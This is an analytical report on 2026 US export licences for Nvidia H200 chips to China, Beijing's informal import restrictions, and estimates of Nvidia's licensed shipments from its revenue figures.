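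The figures for Tencent are harder to reconcile. Anadolu gives the total request for Tencent and its affiliates as 150,000 chips, but J News Network describes a single Nvidia application for 445,000. Nvidia may have reduced its application or withdrawn and refiled it, so the summary might list only the later amount. This discrepancy is a reason not to treat the total of 3.4 million as a precise measure of demand.

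### How much computing power the licences cover

The approved chips add up to between 0.98 million and 1.08 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the remaining chips are AMD's, since AMD's MI325X has about 1.32 times the rated speed of an H100. Selling China that much computing power would have taken two to three and a half years at the pace of legal H20 sales just before the April 2025 ban.

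Exporters requested more than the three million H200s that McGuire had used to estimate the effect of large-scale sales in 2026. His scenario was a fair guess at what they might ask for, but it was more than three times what BIS approved. It also covered only one year, while an application can cover several.

*Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), a Bureau of Industry and Security note about an earlier release of licence data, says that licences are generally valid for four years and that exporters estimate in good faith how much they will want to ship in that time. It adds that companies don't fully use a substantial number of their licences, so many of the 879,868 H200 chips may never ship. If the H200 licences have the usual term, some of the chips could legally ship as late as 2030.

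The American sales cap may also prevent companies from using their licences in full. To export all 300,000 AMD chips in the table, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 MI325Xs to customers in the United States. That is a large number for the smaller of the two companies, and AMD doesn't publish the unit sales needed to check whether it shipped that many.

The BIS tables mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", which is good evidence that BIS had no record of deliveries under those licences by 11 May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". The summary leaves out any licences that BIS granted after 11 May, so 879,868 is not a total for all of 2026.

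The public waited 192 days, or just over six months, to see the summary. For Nvidia's December application, the wait was eleven months, and by then Nvidia had already stopped shipping under its licences. The earlier release was slower still: BIS wrote its note in March 2023, and the data covered licences from the first quarter of 2022. Neither release followed a regular timetable, because each depended on a committee chairman who wanted the information and chose to publish it.

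### Were the licences a mistake?

Mast had opposed the sales from the start. At a hearing in January, he warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Other lawmakers and the expert witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but agreed that more American chips could strengthen its AI and its military. A week later the committee voted 42–2 for Mast's bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would limit the president's options in dealing with China.

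Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips in the records, or 31%. McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that alleged military companies had received so large a share, and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. He described the chips as sent to China, but the records show only approvals.

The Pentagon's list and the January rule use different tests, which weakens the charge. The rule excludes military users and companies on the Entity List, but being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself disqualify a buyer. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. McGuire's objection is therefore partly to the rule itself. One can reasonably object to letting a company the Pentagon links to China's military buy 75,000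 H200s, whichever list it is on.

The committee also complained about middlemen. Several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that Mast called fake companies and suspected were fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported in November that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm answered CNBC's requests for comment, and Mast left open whether BIS had approved sales involving them. The committee said every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". If the reports about the two firms are accurate, that rating is hard to defend for the applications that named them. The licence figures would also be less useful for tracking chips, since a chip could leave the United States legally and then go to someone other than the named buyer.

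The administration argues that controlled sales benefit the United States. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Commerce answered the criticism in November by pointing to the rule's extra security requirements, and a BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Nvidia said that its review had lasted more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

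Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, made a similar point. He said BIS had approved only about one chip in four, which did not look like approving everything "willy nilly". But the ratio is weak evidence of careful review. Exporters can request as many chips as they like, and the 3.4 million requested was probably more than the American sales cap allowed. Some of the chips that BIS had not approved by 11 May may also have been in pending applications.

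The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited quantities, as Nvidia said, but applied much the same limit to a ride-hailing company as to China's largest cloud providers. A review that weighed each buyer's security risks separately would probably have produced more varied numbers. BIS may have varied the conditions for each buyer instead, but as it warned in 2023, aggregate licence figures do not reflect the conditions attached to approvals.

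## How has Beijing held back purchases, and how is this known?

A US export licence allows a chip to leave the United States, but a Chinese company also needs import approval from Beijing to bring it into the mainland. Beijing has never published a quota for Nvidia's chips or a list of companies that may import them. Since July 2025, Chinese officials have restricted purchases mostly by calling companies into meetings and telling them what to do. The public knows about those meetings from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

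| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Internet regulator summons Nvidia over the H20's security | Published statement |
| July–August 2025 | Officials tell companies to justify H20 purchases, or to avoid the chip | Unnamed people, whose accounts differ |
| September 2025 | Authorities find that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Official finding |
| September 2025 | Internet regulator tells companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed people |
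| By October 2025 | Customs officers inspect chip shipments more strictly | Unnamed people |
| By November 2025 | Authorities bar foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres | Two unnamed people |
| Mid-January 2026 | Customs authorities say H200s may not enter | Unnamed people |
| Late January 2026 | Ministries conditionally approve H200 purchases | Unnamed people; Nvidia had not heard |
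| July 2026 | Officials promise some companies limited H200 purchases | Unnamed people, two outlets |
| August 2026 | Small batches of H200s enter, but most are to stay off the mainland | Two unnamed people |
| November 2026 | Beijing still withholds approval for large-scale imports | Unnamed people |

Beijing made only two of these measures public, and neither told anyone to stop buying chips.

### From the H20 to state-funded data centres

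The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over security concerns about the H20 in the same month that Washington promised to let sales of the chip resume. According to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, the CAC wanted explanations and supporting documents under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. The CAC noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said American experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Nvidia's reply that its products had no backdoors, or hidden ways to access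 or control them remotely.

Within two weeks, three news organisations had published different accounts of what officials were telling Chinese buyers. Reuters published the mildest, which Deccan Chronicle carried as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. It reported that officials had asked Tencent, ByteDance and others why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy Chinese ones, but had not ordered them to stop. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices that discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. The Information, a technology news site, reported that at a meeting with more than a dozen companies, the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases.

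All three accounts may be accurate. Several agencies held meetings over several weeks, and they may not have told every company the same thing. A company that depends on its regulator's goodwill may also treat a pointed question as an order. Reuters later moved towards the stricter account, writing in January 2026 that Beijing had in effect blocked H20 sales from around August. Nvidia's roughly $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October is consistent with this, although Kress also blamed Chinese competition.

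In September the CAC told companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), which relied on its own unnamed sources. The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that buyers can also use for AI, and Nvidia designed it to stay within the American limits. Bloomberg reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips before the CAC's order. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, noted that the news came only days after the antitrust finding.

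It is unclear whether the September order covered other Nvidia chips. The Financial Times first reported that it applied to "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, so Bloomberg had to correct its summary, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Three weeks later, the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* again described an order to end testing and purchases of all Nvidia products. The newspaper may have learned more by then, or it may have repeated its original wording. Huang's public response that the two governments "have larger agendas to work out", reported in Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025), neither confirmed the order nor described its scope.

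The customs crackdown added physical checks to the instructions that regulators had given buyers. The Financial Times reported that customs officers had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as someone paid the duty. Officers now went to major ports to check that companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. They later widened the checks to other advanced chips, including those that Washington bars from China, and some officials looked for false declarations on past imports. The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports* noted that China's customs agency did not respond to questions about the checks. If the account is right, Chinese customs officers were also helping to enforce American export controls, since both governments now had reasons to stop smuggled chips.

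The rule on data centres could have affected more buyers than any earlier measure. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story, new projects that had received any state money could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, and Reuters used government tenders to count more than $100 billion of it for AI projects since 2021.

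The rule may not have covered most Chinese data centres. The two people who described it did not identify the agency behind it, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. One of them cited a privately developed project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips and was on hold. This example is good evidence that some officials enforced the rule, but a single case is little help in estimating how many chips the rule kept out.

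### A ban and an approval in the same month

Beijing began restricting H200 purchases before Washington had finished its rules for selling the chip. On 7 January 2026, RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* cited a report from The Information that officials had asked some companies to halt H200 orders that week, and that Beijing would probably require purchases of Chinese AI chips.

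On 13 January, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities also told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that the chips could not enter China. One person told Reuters the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The officials gave no reasons and did not describe the measure as formal or temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it covered orders companies had already placed. Officials were discussing exemptions for research and universities.

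Two weeks later, Reuters reported that China had approved its first H200 imports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could together buy more than 400,000 chips, and other companies were waiting for later approvals, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). The approvals came while Huang was visiting China. But the next day he told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had received no such information and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

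Further reporting explained part of the contradiction. The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* reported that the industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by the three companies and by the AI developer DeepSeek, but that China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was still deciding the terms. The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* recounted an earlier warning from another Reuters source that the approvals were too restrictive and that customers weren't turning them into orders. Chinese buyers could therefore have had approval in principle while Nvidia had no orders it could fill.

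The 400,000 figure turned out to be a poor guide to imports. In mid-May, Reuters reported that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to the roughly ten companies with American clearance, and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* added that Beijing had told its technology sector to wait. Kress said the same month that the H200 had brought in no revenue from China and that Nvidia was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed". Adding 400,000 H200s to China's stock in January would have overstated its computing power by about a year's worth of H20 sales at their pace before the April 2025 ban.

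### The limited approvals of summer 2026

On 8 July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s. To get approval, each company had to say how many it needed and why. Officials had not settled the total, but it might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). That article, a Bloomberg story, attributes the account to two unnamed people. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) relays that a total that low would be less than half of what the companies had requested.

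The South China Morning Post had its own source for the easing, who said the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of chips (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The policy change is therefore better supported than the number, which comes only from The Information and was a forecast of a decision officials had not yet made.

If the forecast was right, Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's. Washington had approved at least 272,000 Nvidia chips by 11 May. A Chinese total below 200,000 would have left at least 72,000 of them licensed by Washington but not allowed into the mainland. That total would also have been less than half the number Reuters had reported as approved in January.

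The Information also reported that the chips were for training AI models, and that Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). Reuters repeated this in November, in a story AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The division makes technical sense because a small allowance of H200s is more useful in training, where the chip has its largest advantage. But it would be difficult to enforce, because a company can switch a chip between training and inference without moving it.

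Quaggin (2026) noted in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's July remark about how few H200s had shipped covered both the mainland and Hong Kong. The remark is no reason to doubt the reports of an easing, because they described future purchases. In August, the Financial Times reported that the first small batches had entered the mainland, with about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent.

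### Which government wanted the chips kept off the mainland?

The August report also described an unusual condition, that most of the H200s each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside mainland China. Some versions of the story don't specify who set it. The summary in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says only that most of each "U.S.-licensed allowance" must stay outside the mainland, which could easily suggest that Washington set the condition.

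Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Washington had cleared the purchases but Beijing wanted the hardware kept outside the mainland to support the growth of Chinese chipmakers. Chinese regulators had told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

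The American rules support the same conclusion. Washington has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, so moving a chip from one to the other makes little difference to the aims of the January rule. The rule also favours users inside China, so Washington had no obvious reason to push the chips out of the country. Chinese customs, by contrast, treats an H200 as an import when it crosses from Hong Kong into the mainland, so Hong Kong suits both governments as a location for the chips.

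The size of the allowance is less certain. The Financial Times put it at up to 100,000 chips per company, but Reuters had reported 75,000 in May, and the American records show several approvals for exactly 75,000. Washington may have raised the limit after 11 May, when the records end, or the newspaper's sources may have been imprecise. A company that brought 10,000 chips into the mainland would have to keep 65,000 elsewhere if the allowance were 75,000, or 90,000 if it were 100,000.

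Companies would have trouble using that many chips in Hong Kong. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, on the computer hardware site Tom's Hardware, said in its headline that the city cannot power them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 65,000 of them need about 45 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, and several companies would be looking for that much power at once. Permission to ship to Hong Kong may therefore have been mainly permission to store chips there. By November, Reuters' sources described a large stockpile in the city.

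### Why hold back chips that companies want?

Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of these measures than any other motive. In August 2025, officials were asking buyers why they didn't choose domestic suppliers. By October, according to the Financial Times, senior officials had concluded that Chinese chips performed about as well as the ones Nvidia made for China. China also aimed to triple its output of advanced chips in 2026. The measures were strictest where Chinese companies offered competitive alternatives. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20, which Huawei could match, but later allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were still far behind. TRT World reported that officials had discussed requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips before importing foreign ones.

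This motive does not fully explain why Beijing also blocked the H200 in January 2026, when Chinese factories had no equivalent to offer. Officials may have thought that large imports of H200s would take customers from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips were slower. The Straits Times cites a similar concern as part of the reason for the delays.

Security is the only motive a Chinese regulator has given in a published statement about the H20. According to Xinhua, the CAC cited allegations and American experts but did not report finding a backdoor itself. One of Reuters' sources said officials also worried that the documents Nvidia requested from Chinese customers for American government review might contain client data. The H200 rule's questions about customers and remote users would have increased that worry.

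Fear of espionage or remote shutdown also fits the advice against using H20s for government work. It may also help explain the preference for Chinese chips in inference, since a chip running a model handles the public's questions as they arrive. But it is hard to see why a chip that threatens Chinese users' data in Shenzhen would be safe in Hong Kong while doing work for the same company. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which sounds more like a campaign against a foreign product than a response to a security flaw.

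The evidence that Beijing was bargaining with Washington is mostly timing. In January, Reuters listed bargaining and protection for Chinese chipmakers as possible explanations for the H200 block, but officials had given its sources no reason. When the approvals followed two weeks later, Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described them as a sign of better relations before Trump's planned April visit.

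Other dates fit the theory less well. The report on state-funded data centres came out the week after Trump and President Xi Jinping had met, during a truce in the trade war. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, while the chips were held up, but the reported easing came only in July, and none of the reports tied it to an American concession. Beijing may still have valued the restrictions as something it could relax later. The evidence is consistent with this, but almost any sequence of tightening and loosening would be too, so the theory is difficult to test.

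Chinese companies wanted the chips even as Beijing held back purchases. By December 2025, they had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to The Standard, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. These orders probably exceed what the companies would have bought, because buyers who expect rationing have reason to order more than they need. Prices are better evidence of demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters.

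The Information's sources said that this demand helped persuade the authorities to allow some purchases in July. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to close China's computing gap in the near term. Analysts quoted by Feng called the easing a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Their explanation accounts for the small numbers, the restriction to training and the chips held in Hong Kong better than the others do.

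### What an outsider can check

A congressional committee eventually published how many chips the US would let each of several buyers receive, but nobody has published how many Beijing would let them buy. According to Tom's Hardware, the NDRC decides on each purchase separately, so there may be no fixed total to leak. The ministries could correct a wrong number, but they usually do not respond to reporters. When Bloomberg covered the July report, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said that China opposed the "politicisation" of technology and gave no details about import approvals.

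Informal guidance also lets officials approve some purchases while a general refusal stays in force. An instruction to buy H200s only if necessary bans most purchases, but an official can later decide that a particular purchase is necessary without withdrawing the instruction. Reuters described roughly this situation on 6 November 2026, reporting that large-scale imports were still unapproved but some chips had already entered China. Someone who had heard only part of this could have put licensed imports at zero or assumed that the block was over.

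News stories add support for a claim only when they have their own sources. Deccan Chronicle and Tom's Hardware reported the August deliveries, but both relied on the Financial Times and its two sources, so they add no further support. The July easing has better support because the South China Morning Post found its own source. Reuters strengthened the August account in November by citing three sources of its own on the chips that had entered China.

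Nvidia's accounts provide a partial check on these reports. Up to May 2026, they showed small H20 sales and no H200 revenue, which fits the reports of restrictions much better than the report of 400,000 approved chips. A refusal can stop the trade by itself, as with the American ban on the H20, but approved chips are delivered only after officials settle the conditions and buyers accept them. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to reports that Beijing has blocked a chip than to reports that it has approved a particular quantity.

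Nvidia's revenue may be a weaker check on imports from now on. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but those already in Hong Kong can still enter the mainland if Beijing allows it. Nvidia may already have recorded the sale of many of these chips, in which case a large number could be imported without adding to its reported revenue.

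## How many licensed chips has Nvidia shipped?

The US government began allowing licensed sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, and by 25 October Nvidia had sold between $2.4 billion and $3.3 billion of licensed chips there. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 to 122,000 H200s. Most of the sales came in one quarter, for which Nvidia had forecast none. Nvidia told investors 23 days after that quarter ended that it was no longer shipping the chips.

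### The sales in each quarter

| Quarter ended | Data-centre revenue | Licensed H200 sales to China | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $62.3 billion | None | February, from a Commerce official |
| 26 April 2026 | $75.2 billion | None | May, from Kress |
| 26 July 2026 | $89.0 billion | Less than $0.89 billion | 26 August, from Nvidia's quarterly report |
| 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion, including any H20s | 17 November, from Kress |

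The January entry follows from the dates. The new rule took effect ten days before the quarter ended, and a Commerce Department official testified in February that the department had not yet approved any H200 sales. Approvals came during the spring, but Kress said in May that the H200 had still brought in no revenue from China.

By then Nvidia seems to have doubted that it could sell all of its H200 supply. In its report for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) disclosed a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, which it attributed to diminished demand. It dated the charge only to the six months from late January, but wrote that its licensed shipments came after the charge, and those had begun by mid-July. Companies usually review their stock when they close a quarter, so the charge probably belongs to the quarter that ended in April.

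The charge was less than a tenth of the $4.5 billion Nvidia took on the H20 a year earlier. The H200 has buyers outside China, so Nvidia loses less when the Chinese market closes. If an H200 costs Nvidia about 25% of its price, the company's average across all products, the charge covered supplies for about 59,000 chips, which might have sold for $1.6 billion at $27,000 each. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, so it had not written off most of them.

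Nvidia gave investors only an upper limit for the quarter to July. It said it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments" and that Hopper shipments to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or less than about $890 million. That limit also covers the H20, which is a Hopper chip. The true figure could be far lower.

As with the H20, Nvidia's revenue by region is a poor guide to its licensed shipments. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong brought in $7.9 billion in the quarter to July. At $27,000 a chip, that would be 292,000 chips, about nine times the most that Nvidia can have shipped under its licences. Revenue from this group was about $4.6 billion in the quarter to April, when Nvidia had no H200 revenue from China.

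The $2.4 billion for the quarter to October comes from Kress's remarks on the earnings call. Reuters and Bloomberg both reported it, the latter in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Because both reports rely on the same call, they confirm what Kress said but are not independent evidence of the sales. The figure is at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's.

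Licensed sales to China were still a small part of Nvidia's business, at 2.2% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. Total data-centre revenue had grown from $62.3 billion in the quarter to January, according to Nvidia's February results (Nvidia, 2026), to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, according to its November release. The H20's share was much larger before the ban, so Nvidia had a stronger reason to report it separately. If licensed sales restart at a low level, Nvidia may again give investors only an upper limit, or no figure.

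### What did Kessler tell Congress?

On 14 July, twelve days before the July quarter ended, Kessler gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee the first official account of H200 deliveries. He said there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. He called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin's report of the hearing. His summary covered "H200s and equivalents", so it presumably included AMD's MI325X.

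Kessler runs BIS, which receives the inspection certificates and can see the export filings companies make when goods leave the country, so he was well placed to know. He also had a reason to stress how small the exports were, because members were criticising his department for approving the licences. But the department had already given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so some of the people listening could have caught a seriously misleading answer.

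The testimony included no shipment figure. If Nvidia had shipped 10,000 H200s by then, that would have been less than 4% of the 272,000 or more Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by 11 May, and the sales would have made up about 0.3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. An official could fairly call that minimal, even though a Chinese developer that received all 10,000 would have a large training cluster.

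Nvidia's wording has the same problem. The company told investors that its licences allowed it to ship "small amounts" of H200s. At $27,000 each, 272,000 chips would cost $7.3 billion, which is small only compared with Nvidia's data-centre sales of more than ten times that amount per quarter.

Kessler's testimony is more useful for dating the first shipments. Reuters had found no deliveries in mid-May, so shipments began in the two months before the hearing. The testimony also fits Nvidia's limit for the July quarter, but the two cover slightly different periods, and Nvidia could have shipped more in the quarter's last twelve days than in all the weeks before.

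It was out of date within fifteen weeks of the hearing, by which time Nvidia had sold at least $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. The licence total of 11 May may also have been too low by the day Kessler testified. Reuters reported that day that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval for Nvidia and AMD chips.

### From dollars to chips

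The best price to use for China is about $27,000 per H200. Chinese companies had agreed to pay that much for the H200s they had ordered by December 2025, according to The Standard, and it is within Epoch AI's range of $22,000 to $30,000.

Those orders came before the 25% tariff took effect, but Nvidia told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to. The December price is therefore still a reasonable guide, unless something other than the tariff changed it.

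- Quarter to July: 1% × $89.0 billion = $890 million, and $890 million ÷ $27,000 ≈ 33,000 H200s at most
- Quarter to October: $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 H200s

This assumes that customers paid only for chips. If they bought complete servers, the 38% mark-up that Epoch AI cites for H100 servers would raise the revenue per chip from $27,000 to about $37,300 and cut the October estimate to 64,000 chips.

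| Price per H200 | July quarter, chips only (at most) | July quarter, whole servers (at most) | October quarter, chips only | October quarter, whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 40,000 | 29,000 | 109,000 | 79,000 |
| $25,000 | 36,000 | 26,000 | 96,000 | 70,000 |
| $27,000 | 33,000 | 24,000 | 89,000 | 64,000 |
| $30,000 | 30,000 | 22,000 | 80,000 | 58,000 |

The October estimate runs from 58,000 to 109,000 chips, nearly a factor of two. The chips-only columns are probably closer for most of Nvidia's sales, because many of its direct customers are manufacturers that build the servers themselves. It is less clear whether that was also true of the licensed sales to China. Rounding matters much less, changing the estimate by about 2% either way, since a figure of $2.4 billion could mean anything from $2.35 billion to $2.45 billion.

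Some of the chips could also be H20s, since Kress referred to Hopper products and not specifically to H200s. An H20 costs less than half as much as an H200, so including some would raise the number of chips but lower their total computing power. If a tenth of the revenue came from H20s at $11,500 each, Nvidia would have sold about 21,000 H20s and 80,000 H200s. The total would be 101,000 chips instead of 89,000, but only 83,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing had been discouraging H20 purchases for a year, so it seems unlikely that H20s made up a large share of sales.

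Prices inside China can't be used for this conversion because they include resellers' mark-ups, while Nvidia's revenue reflects only what its own customers paid. By late October 2026, mainland sellers were asking the equivalent of over $100,000 a chip for H200 servers. Dividing $2.4 billion by that price would give fewer than 24,000 chips, which is too low.

In the October quarter, Nvidia's Chinese customers bought about as much computing power under license as they had been on course to buy before the April 2025 ban, for roughly a third of the money. Legal H20 sales before the ban were heading for 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, for $7 billion to $8 billion. Licensed sales in the October quarter came to about 89,000 H100-equivalents, for $2.4 billion.

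The comparison is quite different for running models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than computing speed. The 550,000 to 800,000 H20s that Nvidia was on course to sell in a quarter before the ban would have had five to seven times the combined memory bandwidth of 89,000 H200s. The October quarter could therefore count as a recovery for a company that wanted to train a large model, but a company that mainly served users was still getting much less bandwidth than in early 2025.

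Nvidia used only part of its licences. At $27,000 per chip, its sales over the two quarters come to 89,000 to 122,000 chips, or 15% to 45% of the 272,000 to 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by 11 May. Any later approvals would lower that share. The range is wide mainly because the split between Nvidia and AMD is unclear for about 308,000 chips in the published licence records.

### Forecasts and the November halt

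On 26 August, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to October, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion. Licensed sales to China contributed $2.4 billion, almost a third of the amount by which Nvidia beat its forecast.

Nvidia left China out of the forecast even though it did not necessarily expect zero sales there. It had begun shipping H200s before the quarter started, and was a month into the quarter when it published the forecast. It excluded China because Beijing could stop the sales at any time, and investors punish a company more for missing its forecast than for beating it. In August 2025, Nvidia also left the H20 out of its forecast, then sold about $50 million of the chips. Nvidia has thus excluded China before sales of $50 million and before sales of $2.4 billion, so the exclusion is almost useless for estimating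 how many chips will ship.

The $0.4 billion charge was a poor guide for a similar reason. Nvidia took it because demand for the H200 had fallen, but within two quarters it sold more H200s to China than the charge probably covered.

Kress's statement of 17 November went further than either. She again left licensed Hopper sales out of the forecast, as Betz (2026) also reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, but she added that "we are no longer shipping" them. A company leaves revenue it can't count on out of its forecast, but the shipping remark described what Nvidia was doing that day, which she would have known.

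AsiaOne noted that Kress did not explain why Nvidia had stopped or say whether it would start again. Nvidia is unlikely to have run out of licences, since it had probably shipped less than half of what BIS had approved. The tariff is not a convincing explanation either. The duty on a $27,000 chip would be at most $6,750, and the chip itself might cost Nvidia about the same. Nvidia would still make about $13,500 on each chip, or half the price, though that is much less than its usual margin.

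Beijing's restrictions are the most likely cause. In August, Nvidia had already blamed them for not selling everything its licences allowed, and Reuters reported in early November that China was still withholding approval for large-scale imports. Buyers with H200s waiting in Hong Kong also had little reason to order more. The role of American politics is less clear. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed first chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle. That could refer to Beijing, Washington or both.

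Supply may also have contributed. Nvidia reported some supply constraints in August while producing both Blackwell and its newer Rubin systems. But it had just written off some of its H200 supply as excess, so a shortage of H200s in particular would be surprising.

The last sales figure excludes any licensed chips that Nvidia sold between 26 October and the halt in mid-November, which would count towards the following quarter. Kress's forecast for that quarter included none, but this is only weak evidence that there were few, because the August forecast had been a poor guide to sales. The quarter lasts 14 weeks instead of the usual 13 and ends on 31 January 2027, so Nvidia's next regular sales figures are unlikely before late February.

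The halt could also end before then. BIS licences generally last four years, and Kress did not say that Nvidia had given its licences up. She was running the company temporarily after Huang resigned the week before. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Huang was chief executive again by 3 December, when he testified about export controls. The estimate of 89,000 to 122,000 chips therefore covers sales up to 25 October, and the halt was Nvidia's position as of 17 November.

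### Could customs statistics confirm the sales?

Licensed H200s pass through the United States, so American customs records could in principle be used to check Nvidia's figures without relying on its accounts. The first difficulty is finding the chips in those records, because H200 hardware could fall under at least four codes in the Harmonized System, the international list of product codes that customs agencies use to classify goods.

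| Code | What it covers | H200 hardware it might include |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers in the form of integrated circuits | A packaged chip |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers | A board carrying several H200s |
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | A server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | An add-in card |

None of these codes is specific to AI chips. Code 8473.30, for example, also covers ordinary computer parts worth a few dollars.

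A rise would be hard to detect in import statistics. Customers headquartered in the United States bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to July, and much of that hardware enters the country from Asia under the same customs codes. Nvidia's data-centre revenue then grew by $18.6 billion from the July quarter to the October quarter, nearly eight times its licensed sales to China, so it would be easy to mistake an extra $2.4 billion of imports for ordinary growth.

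The value on the import declaration may be much lower than $2.4 billion. Importers declare the price of goods when sold for export to the United States, which could be what Nvidia paid a manufacturer rather than what its Chinese customer paid. Nvidia's costs in the October quarter were about 25% of its revenue. If it declared the chips at roughly that share of their sale price, H200s that it later sold for $2.4 billion would appear in the import statistics as about $600 million.

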